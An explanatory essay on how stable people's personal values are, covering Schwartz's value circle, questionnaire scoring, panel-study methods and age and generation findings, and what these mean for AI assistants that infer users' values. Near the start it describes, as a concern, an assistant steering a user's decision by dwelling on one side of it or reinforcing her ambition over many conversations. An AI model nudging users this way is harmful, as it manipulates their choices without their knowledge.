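# How stable human values are, and what that means for aligning AI to them

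## What personal values are and how they are measured

Personal values are the broad goals, such as security, achievement or helping others, that people treat as guides across many situations. Developers of AI assistants generally want their systems to serve these goals, which is harder if the goals change. Suppose a 26-year-old woman uses an assistant for most of her planning, and after a year its record of her choices and remarks ranks her career above nearly everything else. Three years later she is offered a better-paid job in another city, but her partner wants to stay where they are, and she asks the assistant what to weigh up. By now she may care more about the relationship than the record suggests. Or she may care even more about her career, after several hundred conversations with an assistant that took her ambition for granted and kept coming back to it. Rahman, Sadek and Desai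 (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, use a similar job offer to point out that an assistant can influence someone without recommending anything, by listing considerations on both sides but dwelling longer on one of them.

Aligning an AI system means getting it to act on the goals of the people it serves, not on a stand-in that only looked like those goals during training. Nobody writes the goals down in full, so developers infer them from what people do. In one widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two answers to the same request. A separate model learns to predict their picks, and developers then train the assistant to give answers that score well with that model. Companies may add ratings from users after release, and an assistant with a memory may keep notes on what a particular user chose or said. All of this evidence consists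 of choices and judgements that people made at some moment. Inferring a person's values from a choice can fail because the choice reflected something else, or because the person has since changed.

### Values, attitudes, preferences, traits and norms

Most current research on values builds on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, lists six features of values. They are beliefs tied to emotion, so a person who prizes independence gets upset when something threatens it. They refer to desirable goals. They apply across situations, at work as much as at home. People use them as standards for judging actions, policies and other people. Each person also ranks them by importance, and this ranking is the person's value priorities. Finally, action usually depends on trade-offs among several competing values rather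 than on one value alone.

Helpfulness can illustrate how values differ from attitudes, preferences, personality traits and social norms. A woman who holds helpfulness as a value has the goal of being useful to other people wherever she is, and she judges her own conduct by it. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing, such as her support for a law that gives carers paid leave. A preference ranks one option over another, such as helping a friend move house this Saturday over going to a concert. A personality trait is a tendency in how someone behaves, thinks and feels, so she is helpful in this sense if she often helps people, whether or not she thinks it important. A social norm is an expectation that a group shares, for example that neighbours bring food to a household with a new baby, and she can comply with it without caring about it.

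Psychologists disagree about whether personal values are distinct from personality traits. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes kindness as a motive, which is a value, from kindness as a habit, which is a trait. It also reports the opposing view, that values are only the surface of basic traits. Some evidence supports that view, since traits predict later values better than values predict later traits. But values are more closely related than traits to religiosity and voting, while traits are more closely related to emotional well-being, which would be odd if values and traits were the same thing.

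The difference between values and attitudes matters more for anyone who wants to learn values from choices. Schwartz warns against inferring values from opinions, because several values can lie behind any one opinion. Going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and care for others all at once, while sacrificing some pleasure and independence. Circumstances also affect the opinions people give. One older survey sorted people into "materialists" and "postmaterialists" by asking which national goals they put first, and one of the materialist options was fighting rising prices. When researchers replaced that option with creating more jobs, the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs option produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices option produced more when inflation was high. The respondents' deeper goals need not have differed. Similarly,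 an assistant that sees someone turn down several expensive holidays can't tell from that alone whether the person values thrift or is just short of money this year.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Schwartz derived ten basic values from three requirements that he takes to be universal: people must meet their biological needs, they must coordinate with one another, and their groups must survive. Conformity, for instance, follows from coordination and group survival, because both require people to restrain impulses that would hurt others. The table lists the ten values in their order around a circle, so security, in the last row, is next to power, in the first.

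| Value | Central goal | Value group |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success that others recognise as competence | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Shared by self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Thinking, choosing and creating for oneself | Openness to change |
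| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Conformity | Holding back from what would upset others or break social rules | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Conservation |

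The circle is meant to show which values a person can pursue in the same act. Seeking personal success tends to raise one's standing over others, so achievement and power go together. It also takes time and attention away from people who need help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Chasing novelty wears away old customs, so stimulation conflicts with tradition. The closer two values are on the circle, the more similar their motives, and values on opposite sides conflict most. The two broad conflicts are between openness to change and conservation, and between self-enhancement and self-transcendence. In a short summary of the theory, Schwartz (2022) adds that people can and do pursue opposing values, but at different times and in different settings rather than in a single act. He also groups openness to change with self-enhancement, because both mainly concern a person's own interests,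 and conservation with self-transcendence, because both mainly concern relations with others. The job offer in another city creates a conflict between these two groups, because the person has to weigh advancement against a partner.

The evidence for the circle comes from multidimensional scaling, a statistical technique that places items close together on a map if people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too. If the theory is right, the ten values should appear on the map in the predicted order. Schwartz reports that they did, with local deviations, in 210 samples from 67 countries. Most of the samples consisted of schoolteachers or undergraduates, so they vary more by country than by social group. Researchers in 18 countries also added values they thought the list had missed, and these grouped with the existing ten.

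In 2012 Schwartz and his colleagues divided the ten values into 19 narrower ones on the same circle. Schwartz and Cieciuch, in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested the matching questionnaire on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 reliably in the vast majority of cultural groups, and two more in most. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* reports that earlier attempts to confirm the theory in China gave inconsistent results. The four broad groups of values are therefore safer to rely on than the 19 narrower values, and much of the research on how values change uses them.

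People who share the same circle of values can still rank them differently, although average priorities differ less than one might expect. Elster, Bardi and colleagues (2026) surveyed adults in the United States, China and Malaysia for *On being better than average in values*. Power ranked last of the ten values in all three countries. Benevolence ranked first in the American sample, and security ranked first in the other two.

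### The portrait questionnaire and centred scores

People asked directly how much they value "freedom" have to interpret an abstract word. Schwartz's alternative, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, gives them short descriptions of other people and never uses the word "value". One portrait describes someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things (power), and another describes someone who likes to think up new ideas and do things in an original way (self-direction). For each portrait, respondents answer "How much like you is this person?" by ticking one of six boxes, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", which researchers score from 1 to 6. Schwartz and his co-workers simplified the language until eleven-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. The European Social Survey, conducted across Europe every two years, uses 21 portraits, and the version for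 the nineteen values has 57.

Some people give nearly every item a high rating, while others stay near the middle of the scale. To remove this difference, researchers usually centre the scores by subtracting a person's mean rating over all the items from each of that person's ratings. A positive centred score means that the value matters more to that person than their values do on average, and a negative score means that it matters less.

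To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the woman with the job offer gives each value group one rating at twenty-six and another at twenty-nine.

| Value group | Rating at 26 | Centred | Rating at 29 | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 4 | 0 | 6 | +1 |
| Self-enhancement | 3 | −1 | 5 | 0 |
| Conservation | 4 | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| Self-transcendence | 5 | +1 | 5 | 0 |
| Her mean rating | 4 | | 5 | |

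Her rating for self-transcendence is 5 both times, but its centred score falls from +1 to 0 because her other ratings went up. If she had ticked 6 for all four at twenty-nine, her rating for self-transcendence would have risen and its centred score would still have dropped to 0. She used to rate concern for others above her other goals and no longer does, but it would be wrong to report that she cares less about other people. Centred scores across a full set of values always sum to zero, so if one rises, at least one other must fall. For this reason, Rahman and colleagues publish the raw averages next to the centred ones.

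Researchers disagree about whether to centre scores at all. Schwartz calls the correction critical, arguing that trade-offs between values drive behaviour. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, reply that a person's mean rating may carry information. Someone who rates every value low may be less guided by values than other people are, and centring removes that information. Centring can also change findings substantially. In a meta-analysis they cite, the correlation between power values and the trait of agreeableness is −.57 with centred scores and −.25 with raw ones. *Well-being as a function of person-country fit in human values* leaves the scores uncentred, partly because people's mean ratings correlate with their well-being.

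Another kind of questionnaire avoids the problem by making people choose between values. Lake and colleagues showed respondents 21 sets of five values and asked them to mark the most and least important in each, so nobody could call everything important. Relative scores seem the right measure of changing priorities. But a fall in a value's relative score is weak evidence that people have stopped caring about it, and readers should check the raw score before concluding that they have.

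### Telling change from difference

A panel study questions the same people repeatedly. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* (Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues, 2025) describes the Dutch LISS panel, which began in 2007 with a random sample of 10,000 households from the population registers. Its members have rated a list of values roughly every year since 2008. Panels show how individuals change, but some people drop out, and not at random. Of the 7,453 Australians who completed the first values survey used by Lake and colleagues, 2,875 remained for the comparison two years later. Those who stayed were older and had initially put more weight on security and less on stimulation than those who left.

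An experiment changes something on purpose. Researchers assign people at random to a treatment or to a control group, which makes the groups alike on average in everything else, and then compare how far each group moved:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

Subtracting the control group's change removes whatever would have happened anyway, including the effect of answering the same kind of questionnaire twice. Experiments show what caused a change, which panel studies leave uncertain, but they usually follow people for minutes or weeks rather than years.

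Two kinds of number recur in the results. A correlation runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two sets of scores go together. If researchers correlate people's scores on security in 2008 with the same people's scores in 2020, a figure near 1 means that people who scored higher than others in 2008 generally did so again in 2020, and 0 means that the early score doesn't help predict the later one. A standardised effect size, written d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread. If a treatment raises the average score by 0.4 points on the six-point scale and the standard deviation is 0.8, then d is 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person would then score higher than about 69% of the control group. By rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Hedges' g is the same quantity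 with a small correction for small samples. Glass's version uses the standard deviation of scores unaffected by the treatment. In their chatbot experiment, Rahman and colleagues took it from the first measurement, before anyone had interacted with the AI.

Many claims about values and age come instead from surveys that compare old and young people at one date. In these surveys, older people fairly consistently put more weight on conservation, and younger people put more on openness to change. Suppose that in 2008 a woman of seventy rates security higher than her granddaughter of twenty does. Growing older may have made her cautious, which would be an age effect. Or she may have been cautious ever since a childhood during the Second World War, which would be a generation effect, and her granddaughter might never come to resemble her. No statistical method can separate these effects using data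 from a single date, because a person's age then determines their year of birth.

Following the same people over time helps, since they age while their year of birth stays the same. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84, measuring their values seven times between 2008 and 2020. But events during those years, such as a financial crisis or a pandemic, can shift everyone's values at once, which researchers call a period effect. Because age is always the current year minus the year of birth, nobody can separate the effects of age, generation and period without a further assumption. Comparing generations within one panel is still informative. If old and young change together, events are the more likely cause, and if only the young change, the cause probably has to do with being young.

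### How far self-reports can be trusted

Nearly all of this research relies on what people say about themselves, and they may claim values they don't hold. Schwartz responds that value scores correlate in the expected ways with voting, purchases, religious observance and even doctors' choice of specialty. In Finland and Israel, the tendency to give flattering answers was unrelated to the values people claimed. But the link with behaviour is uneven. Lake and colleagues cite earlier work in which traditional values correlated at .63 with matching behaviour a year later among people who prized tradition, but at only .22 among those who ranked it low. Self-reports seem to be most informative about the values a person ranks highest.

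People may also describe their own values too favorably. Elster and colleagues had people rate their own values and then those of most others. Americans gave themselves an average of 5.06 out of 6 on benevolence and gave other people 4.54; on power they gave themselves 2.99 and others 4.07. If the respondents were typical Americans, at least one set of ratings must be inaccurate. Elster and colleagues attribute the error mainly to people misjudging others. That may well be right, but the figures alone do not rule out that respondents also flattered themselves. Schwartz stresses that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions unless those values conflict, so they may be working out their answers as they fill in a questionnaire.

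Value questionnaires are also imprecise. When Israeli students completed both the portrait questionnaire and Schwartz's older survey, in which people rate abstract values directly, their scores for the same value correlated at .67 for security, .60 for power and .44 for conformity. Some of the disagreement is not error, because the two questionnaires differ in wording and format. Still, two questionnaires on the same ten values may correlate no better than .6, so a correlation of .6 between measurements taken years apart may partly reflect imprecision rather than a change in people's values.

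## What it means to call values stable

Calling people's values stable can mean that people keep their places relative to one another, that a group's average stays the same, that each person keeps ranking the same goals first, or that very few people change. Any of these can be true while another is false. Researchers have a measure for each. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019), which compares the personality traits of 1,795 Americans in adolescence and fifty years later, uses all four because they are suited to different questions about development. The same measures work for values.

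### Ranks, averages, profiles and individuals

Rank-order stability is how far people keep their positions relative to one another on a value. Researchers report it as the correlation between scores at two dates. Mean-level change is the rise or fall of the group's average. If five people each rated the importance of security one point higher in 2020 than in 2010, the average would rise by one point, but their relative positions would stay the same.

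| Person | 2010 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| Chloe | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| David | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Emma | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The average concern for security stays the same, so someone looking only at mean-level change would report perfect stability. But Ana has gone from caring least about security to caring most, and the correlation between the two dates is −1. In a second example, five other people all become more concerned about security by the same amount.

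| Person | 2010 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Grace | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Hugo | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| Iris | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Jonas | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Average | 3 | 4 | +1 |

Here the correlation is exactly 1, although all five people have changed. A correlation isn't affected by a shift that everyone shares, because the calculation first subtracts each date's average. An assistant using the 2010 ratings would know which of these five cares most about security, but would underestimate how much each of them cares about it. In Ana's group, it would be right about the average but wrong about four of the five people.

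Individual change is how far each person moved, shown in the last column of each table. In Ana's group, the average distance is 2.4 points, ignoring direction.

Profile stability concerns one person's own ordering of values. It is also measured by a correlation, but across that person's values rather than across people. At twenty-six, the woman with the job offer had centred scores of 0 for openness to change, −1 for self-enhancement, 0 for conservation and +1 for self-transcendence. At twenty-nine, her scores were +1, 0, −1 and 0. Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives zero, so the correlation is zero, and her old ordering doesn't help predict her new one. Four scores are too few for a dependable figure, and a real study would use ten values or more. It would also need to compare the result with the correlation between strangers' profiles, which tend to be similar because most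 people put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. A person's resemblance to their earlier self only means much if it exceeds their resemblance to a stranger.

Profile stability is the closest of the four measures to what an assistant needs when helping someone with a trade-off, because a trade-off depends on how that person ranks their own goals. Rank-order stability compares the person with other people, which matters less to a user deciding whether to move to another city.

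### Reading a correlation

Correlations are hard to picture, but there is a way to turn them into plain terms. Pick two people at random and ask whether the one who scored higher at the first date still scores higher at the second. If the scores at the two dates jointly follow a bell curve, the probability is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. To see why, subtract one person's score from the other's at each date. The pair has kept its order if both differences have the same sign, and across random pairs the two differences also correlate at r. Geometrically, a correlation of r corresponds to two directions separated by an angle whose cosine is r, and the signs disagree with a probability equal to that angle divided by 180 degrees. For r = .5 the angle is 60 degrees, so a third of pairs swap places and two thirds don't.

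| Correlation | Chance that two random people keep their order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| .3 | 60% |
| .5 | 67% |
| .7 | 75% |
| .8 | 80% |
| .9 | 86% |
| 1 | 100% |

Even with a correlation of .7, which most psychologists would call high, one in four pairs of people switch order between the two measurements. Many of those pairs started close together, and people who start far apart switch much less often. *Sixteen going on sixty six* reports an average correlation of .23 for personality traits over fifty years, which means that about 57% of pairs kept their order, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

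### How measurement error lowers a correlation

That .23 rises to .31 after a correction for measurement error. The correction rests on reliability, the share of the variance in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. Suppose that scores on a value have a total variance of 1, of which 0.7 is real and 0.3 is error, so the reliability is .7. Suppose also that people's true scores at the two dates correlate at .9. The errors at one date have nothing to do with the errors at the other, so they add nothing to what the two sets of scores share, which is .9 × 0.7 = 0.63. But they do add to the total variance that the correlation divides by, so the observed correlation is .63 instead of .9. In general, if the reliability is the same at both dates,

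observed r = true r × reliability

With a reliability of .6, about 30% of pairs would seem to have swapped places even if nobody's relative position had truly changed.

To correct a correlation for random error, researchers divide it by the reliability, so the result depends on the reliability they use. An observed correlation of .56 becomes .70 if the reliability is .8, .80 if it is .7, and .93 if it is .6, so two researchers with the same data could describe moderate change or hardly any. One common way to estimate reliability is to ask people the same questions again. But *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data* (Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey, 2025) points out that this assumes nobody really changed in between. If some people did, the estimate confuses true change with error. Some errors also make people look more stable than they are. Someone who overstates their concern for others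 by the same amount every time will give very consistent answers, and correcting for random error won't reveal the overstatement.

Random error has little effect on estimates of mean-level change, because the errors cancel out in a large sample. It affects estimates of individual change the most. If a value has a standard deviation of 0.8 points on the six-point scale and a reliability of .7, error alone would make two measurements of the same person differ by more than 1.2 points about 5% of the time.* The woman with the job offer raised her rating for self-enhancement by 2 points, which is probably more than error. If she had raised it by 1 point, we couldn't say with much confidence that she had changed.

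*The threshold is 1.96 × 0.8 × √(2 × (1 − .7)), or about 1.2.

### Settled dispositions or active updating

With a third measurement, researchers can separate lasting change from fluctuation without knowing the reliability in advance. Suppose answers to a question correlate at .7 between 2006 and 2008, and also between 2008 and 2010. If nobody really changed and all the differences in their answers are noise, the answers from 2006 and 2010 should correlate at .7 too, because noise doesn't accumulate. If instead there is no noise and people keep changing in lasting ways, their answers move further from where they started, and the correlation between 2006 and 2010 should fall to .7 × .7 = .49.

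The sociologists Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, built a test on this idea. "Personal culture" is their term for one person's attitudes, values, beliefs and habits. They contrast two accounts of how someone answers the same question year after year:

- Active updating: answer now = previous answer + new influences
- Settled dispositions: answer now = fixed personal baseline + temporary influences

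One of their questions is whether people agree that a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who stays at home. A man who usually agrees might disagree in 2008 because he has just read an alarming article about nurseries. Under active updating, the article has shifted his baseline, and his next answer will start from the new one. Under settled dispositions, the article's influence fades and he goes back to agreeing. "Updating" here means any lasting change of baseline, whether or not the person had a good reason for it.

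To find out which account fits better, Kiley and Vaisey predict people's third answer from their first two:

E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

The left-hand side is the expected third answer, α is a constant, and β is how strongly the two earlier answers together predict the third. The key number is φ, which divides the weight between the two earlier answers. If changes last, the second answer already contains everything useful in the first, and φ is near 1. If people only fluctuate around a baseline, both answers are equally informative about it, and φ is near 0.5. Suppose the man answered 1 (strongly agree) the first time and 3 (disagree) the second, and let α be 0 and β be 1. His predicted third answer is 3 if φ is 1, and 2 if φ is 0.5. Because β and φ are separate, people can give very inconsistent answers to a question and still have a settled disposition on it, in the sense that none of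 the movement lasts.

Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 attitudes and behaviours in the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same American adults three times, about two years apart, in panels running between 2006 and 2014. About 40% of the items showed no sign of updating, and most of the rest showed only weak signs. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and on public behaviours and high-profile issues.

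The test scored each account only on how well it predicted the third answer, so a person who gave the same answer twice and then a different one provided almost no information. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) instead tried to reproduce the average and variance of the answers in each of the three waves, and the covariance between each pair of waves. They fitted four models with updating and two settled models without it, then compared the best model of each kind using a score that rewards fit but penalises complexity. Treating the panels separately gave them 536 data sets. A settled model scored better in 71% of these and an updating model in 16%, while the scores in the rest were too close to favour either.

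Only three items favoured updating in all three panels: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun in the home. Gun ownership is a useful check because a gun stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it, so it should follow the updating pattern. By contrast, questions about social trust, gender and civil liberties favoured a settled model in 86% to 91% of cases.

The 71% supports only a limited claim about stability. Vaisey and Kiley stress that a settled answer can still move a good deal from wave to wave, as long as the movement doesn't last. They also accept that a few people may be changing permanently at rates too low for a sample of this size to detect. The results are good evidence that when an adult's answer differs from the one they gave two years ago, the difference will usually fade, but they are weak evidence about what happens over twenty years, because the study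 covered only four.

### How much people change over longer periods

*Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used 428 measures from six panels in five countries, some of which followed people for decades. Lersch also objected to the choice between the two accounts. In the updating model, only a person's previous answer matters for the next one, but an experience can take years to affect someone's answers. For example, childhood events may shape someone's views on family life only once they start a family. Lersch instead modelled each person's yearly answers as scattered around a straight line, with a starting level and a rate of upward or downward drift that differ from person to person.

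This model fit best on 297 of the 428 items. The settled model fit best on 112, the updating model on none, and the rest were inconclusive. So with longer panels, lasting change turned up on most questions, but it averaged only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. A person who started at the median and moved that far would pass about 3% of the population, though some people may have moved much further than the average.

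Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argue in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that the two sides disagreed less than their headline findings suggest. Kiley and Vaisey's first test found at least a trace of updating on most items, and about a quarter of Lersch's items still fitted the settled model. Both studies sorted questions into those with some change and those with none, but with enough people and enough years, nearly every question shows some change. Edelmann and colleagues instead ask how much change there is.

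They fit Lersch's straight lines to 609 items from seven panels and split the variance in the answers into three parts. One part comes from stable differences, which is how far people's lines lie from one another at the midpoint of the period. Another comes from change, which is the additional variance that the slopes of the lines account for. The remainder is fluctuation, including measurement error. Their measure, ω, leaves fluctuation out:

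ω = change / (change + stable differences)

On a British question about the importance of money, for example, stable differences account for 67% of the variance, change for 16% and fluctuation for 16%. That makes ω equal to 0.16 / 0.83, or 0.19. Across all items, the median ω is 0.094, half the values lie between 0.053 and 0.139, and the highest is 0.26. On average, fluctuation accounts for more than four times as much variance as change does. A later version of *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, covering 610 items, also concludes that change is common but explains only a small share of the systematic variance.

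Edelmann and colleagues also compared Americans with and without a college degree on 183 items. On more than 80% of them, ω was higher among people without a degree. Most of the gaps were under 2 percentage points, but on whether people call themselves liberal or conservative, ω was almost four times as high among non-graduates. The researchers suggest that college may settle people's views, but they warn that age and social class could also produce the pattern. Another possible explanation is that graduates had changed their views before the panel began, since ω counts any change before the first interview as a stable difference, even for someone who joins at seventy.

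A low ω is also weaker evidence about individuals than it seems. Suppose that people's midpoints have a standard deviation of 1, and that over ten evenly spaced surveys half of the people rise steadily by a full standard deviation while the other half fall by as much. Everyone has changed a lot by any ordinary standard, and their true scores at the start and the end correlate at only .6. Yet ω is about 0.09, almost exactly the median that Edelmann and colleagues report, because nobody is ever more than half a standard deviation from their own midpoint and ω uses the squares of these distances, which are smaller still. People in the real panels may have changed much less than this, and the short American panels suggest that most did. But ω measures why people differ from one another, so a low value is better evidence that adult change explains little of the difference between people than that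 each person changes little.

### Who has changed

None of these methods identifies the people who changed. Keskintürk and colleagues break average change down into the share of people who change, how far they move, and the balance between those going up and those going down. An average rise of a tenth of a standard deviation could mean that everyone rose by that amount, or that one person in ten rose by a whole standard deviation and the others stayed put. With perfect measurement, individual answers would show which had happened, but measurement error makes the two cases hard to tell apart.

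About 35% of American adults supported legalising marijuana in 2006, and nearly 60% did less than ten years later. Researchers used a million simulated populations to try to tell whether many people had shifted slightly or a few had shifted a long way. The 911 simulations that closely matched the panel data included both patterns, and the data gave almost no reason to prefer one to the other. The direction of change was much easier to establish.

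Identifying which individuals had changed was harder still. The researchers simulated data in which they knew who had changed, then tried to find those people from their answers alone. They typically found 43% in the marijuana simulations and 36% in simulations based on a question about abortion. The figure was 61% for a question on immigration spending, where the simulated people answered 17 times, as 213 real respondents had done over 34 weeks. More frequent measurement seems to help, but it still left more than a third of the people who had changed undetected. An assistant has to make this judgement about one user, and it can't count on that user answering the same question in the same words every fortnight.

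### From attitudes to values

Most of the items in this dispute are attitudes and behaviours, such as views on abortion or how often people go to church, so applying the results to values is an inference. One reason to expect values to change less is that many of the items on which Edelmann and colleagues found the most change concern things that themselves change, such as confidence in particular political leaders or a person's current finances. Someone can lose confidence in a government because the government got worse, but a broad goal like security isn't an attitude toward a particular outside thing that can change in this way.

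A few of the British items come close to measuring values, though, and their results don't all support the same conclusion. Some items are about how important something is in the respondent's life, and others are about which quality best prepares a child for life.

| British item | Stable differences | Change | Fluctuation | ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of having children | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
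| Importance of being independent | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Importance of money | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Importance of good friends | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Best quality in a child: helping others | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Best quality in a child: obeying parents | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Best quality in a child: thinking for oneself | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Best quality in a child: working hard | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

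All eight of the "importance" items in the survey have an ω between 0.10 and 0.20, above the median for the whole collection. Three of the four child-rearing items in the table show practically no lasting change, even though helping others, obedience and independent thought closely resemble benevolence, conformity and self-direction. Question format may explain part of the gap, since items with more answer options tend to show more change. Another possible reason is that the "importance" items are about the respondent's own life, where a new job or the loss of a friend could change the answer without changing any broad goal. *Are values stable throughout adulthood* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) notes that scholars broadly assume adults' values stay rather stable. Testing that assumption requires panels that measured values themselves.

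## How values change with age

Few panels have measured values for long enough to test whether adults keep them. One of the longest records comes from the Dutch LISS panel, whose members rate 36 goals, such as "an exciting life" and "family security", on a seven-point scale. Leijen and colleagues analysed the 1,599 members who answered in all seven waves between 2008 and 2020. They combined the ratings into scores for all of Schwartz's ten values except tradition, and centred the scores.

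People's positions relative to one another were only moderately stable. Scores on the same value correlated at .53 on average between neighbouring waves, which were one to three years apart, and at .44 between the first and last waves, which were twelve years apart. The twelve-year correlation was lowest for power (.38) and highest for self-direction (.48). If two people were picked at random, the one who scored higher on a value would still score higher in the next wave about 68% of the time, and after twelve years about 65% of the time.

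Each person's ordering of the nine values was more stable. The median profile stability over twelve years was .70, although a quarter of people scored .47 or lower. The median was above .7 for people born before 1965, .66 for those born between 1965 and 1979, and .51 for Millennials, who were 21 on average when the study began. The Millennial figure is the least certain because the sample included only 106 of them.

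Profile figures like these partly reflect an ordering of values that most people share. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026) questioned 465 high-school students four times between the ages of 15 and 18. Average profile stability was .66, but only .45 for the part of each profile that set a student apart from the others. The Dutch figures include the shared ordering, so removing it would probably lower them too.

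### Lasting change or fluctuation

The drop from .53 between neighbouring waves to .44 over twelve years is small, given that the second period is about six times as long. The twelve-year correlation would be only about .02 (the product of the six correlations between neighbouring waves) if every change had lasted, and .53 if all of it had been noise. Because .44 is much closer to .53, much of the instability between waves seems to be temporary fluctuation.

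A simple model gives a rough idea of the proportions. Suppose that a constant share c of the variance in scores reflects people's true positions, and that the correlation between true positions shrinks by the same factor s every year. Neighbouring waves were two years apart on average, so

c × s² = .53 and c × s¹² = .44

Dividing the second equation by the first gives s¹⁰ = .83. True positions would then correlate at about .80 over twelve years, and c would be about .55, so nearly half of the variance at any one time would be fluctuation. The model also predicts correlations of about .54 between waves one year apart and .52 between waves three years apart. The Dutch averages are within .01 of both.

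Several limitations make the .80 a rough estimate. The model counts a disturbance lasting several years as true change, and a lasting habit of overstating some value as true stability. The .80 is also an average over nine values, two of which rest on a single rating. Only 24% of those who first answered stayed for all seven waves, and they were nearly four years older on average, so the panel probably lost some of the people whose values changed most.

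Some of the fluctuation may last for months. In a review of shorter studies, *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu) reports an average correlation of .75 over six weeks and .56 over one to two years. These figures come from other samples and questionnaires, so they are only loosely comparable with those from the Dutch panel. But if the comparison holds, the correlation falls a good deal in the first year or two and very slowly after that, as one would expect if people go through phases and then return to their usual priorities. A single measurement of someone's values could then be wrong because it was taken during an unusual year for them.

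### Who changes, and in which direction

Leijen and colleagues also estimated a yearly rate of change for each value in each generation. Multiplying those rates by twelve gives the average change in centred score over the twelve years of the study. The figures here are for women without higher education.

| Value | Silent generation (68 in 2008) | Baby-boomers (54) | Generation X (37) | Millennials (21) |
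|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Power | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Security | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Universalism | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Self-direction | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Benevolence | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

The youngest group changed most on every value that changed much at all. In the oldest group, the only change distinguishable from zero was a slight fall in self-direction. Hedonism, achievement and conformity did not change reliably in any generation. In 2008 the Millennials had a centred score of 0.60 on hedonism and the oldest generation had 0.08. Average hedonism did not decline reliably in any generation over the next twelve years, so this gap is a difference between generations, unless events happened to cancel out an effect of ageing. Comparing ages only in 2008 would have made it look as if people lose interest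 in pleasure as they get older. Leijen and colleagues conclude that most differences between older and younger adults are differences between generations, with some real change in the young.

Smallenbroek and Stanciu reanalysed the same panel with a much larger sample of 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, most of whom had not answered every time. They stopped at 2019 to exclude the pandemic. They also found that values changed fastest in early adulthood, but they disagree with Leijen and colleagues about particular values. They found that achievement fell by 0.015 standard deviations a year and hedonism rose by 0.008, while benevolence and conformity became more important to younger adults and less important to older ones.

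Part of the disagreement may come from how the two teams sorted the ratings. Leijen and colleagues counted "a world of beauty" towards universalism, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu counted it towards stimulation. Smallenbroek and Stanciu also measured hedonism only by "a comfortable life", without the item "pleasure". Because two teams can get different trends for hedonism from the same survey, a claim about how one narrow value changes with age needs evidence from more than one panel.

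Smallenbroek and colleagues used two German panels that followed people from their twenties into their forties. One consists of peace activists and sympathisers, most of them highly educated. The main analysis covers 242 of them between 1999 and 2017. Their average score for conservation rose by 0.5 on a nine-point scale. Self-transcendence rose by 0.2 and self-enhancement fell by 0.2, while openness to change dipped in their thirties and then recovered. The other panel is a general population sample of 7,833 people, who gave 19,566 sets of answers between 1990 and 2016. Among those without a degree, conservation rose by about 0.4 on a four-point scale, and self-enhancement and openness to change each fell by about as much.

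That rise in conservation is less convincing than it looks. The survey of the general population was not designed around Schwartz's theory, and its measure of conservation covers only two goals, having a happy partnership and having children. Between 21 and 45, many people come to care more about these goals without caring more about tradition or social order. The activists' questionnaire asked about social order, politeness and respect for tradition, so the rise among activists is better evidence, although they are a very unusual group.

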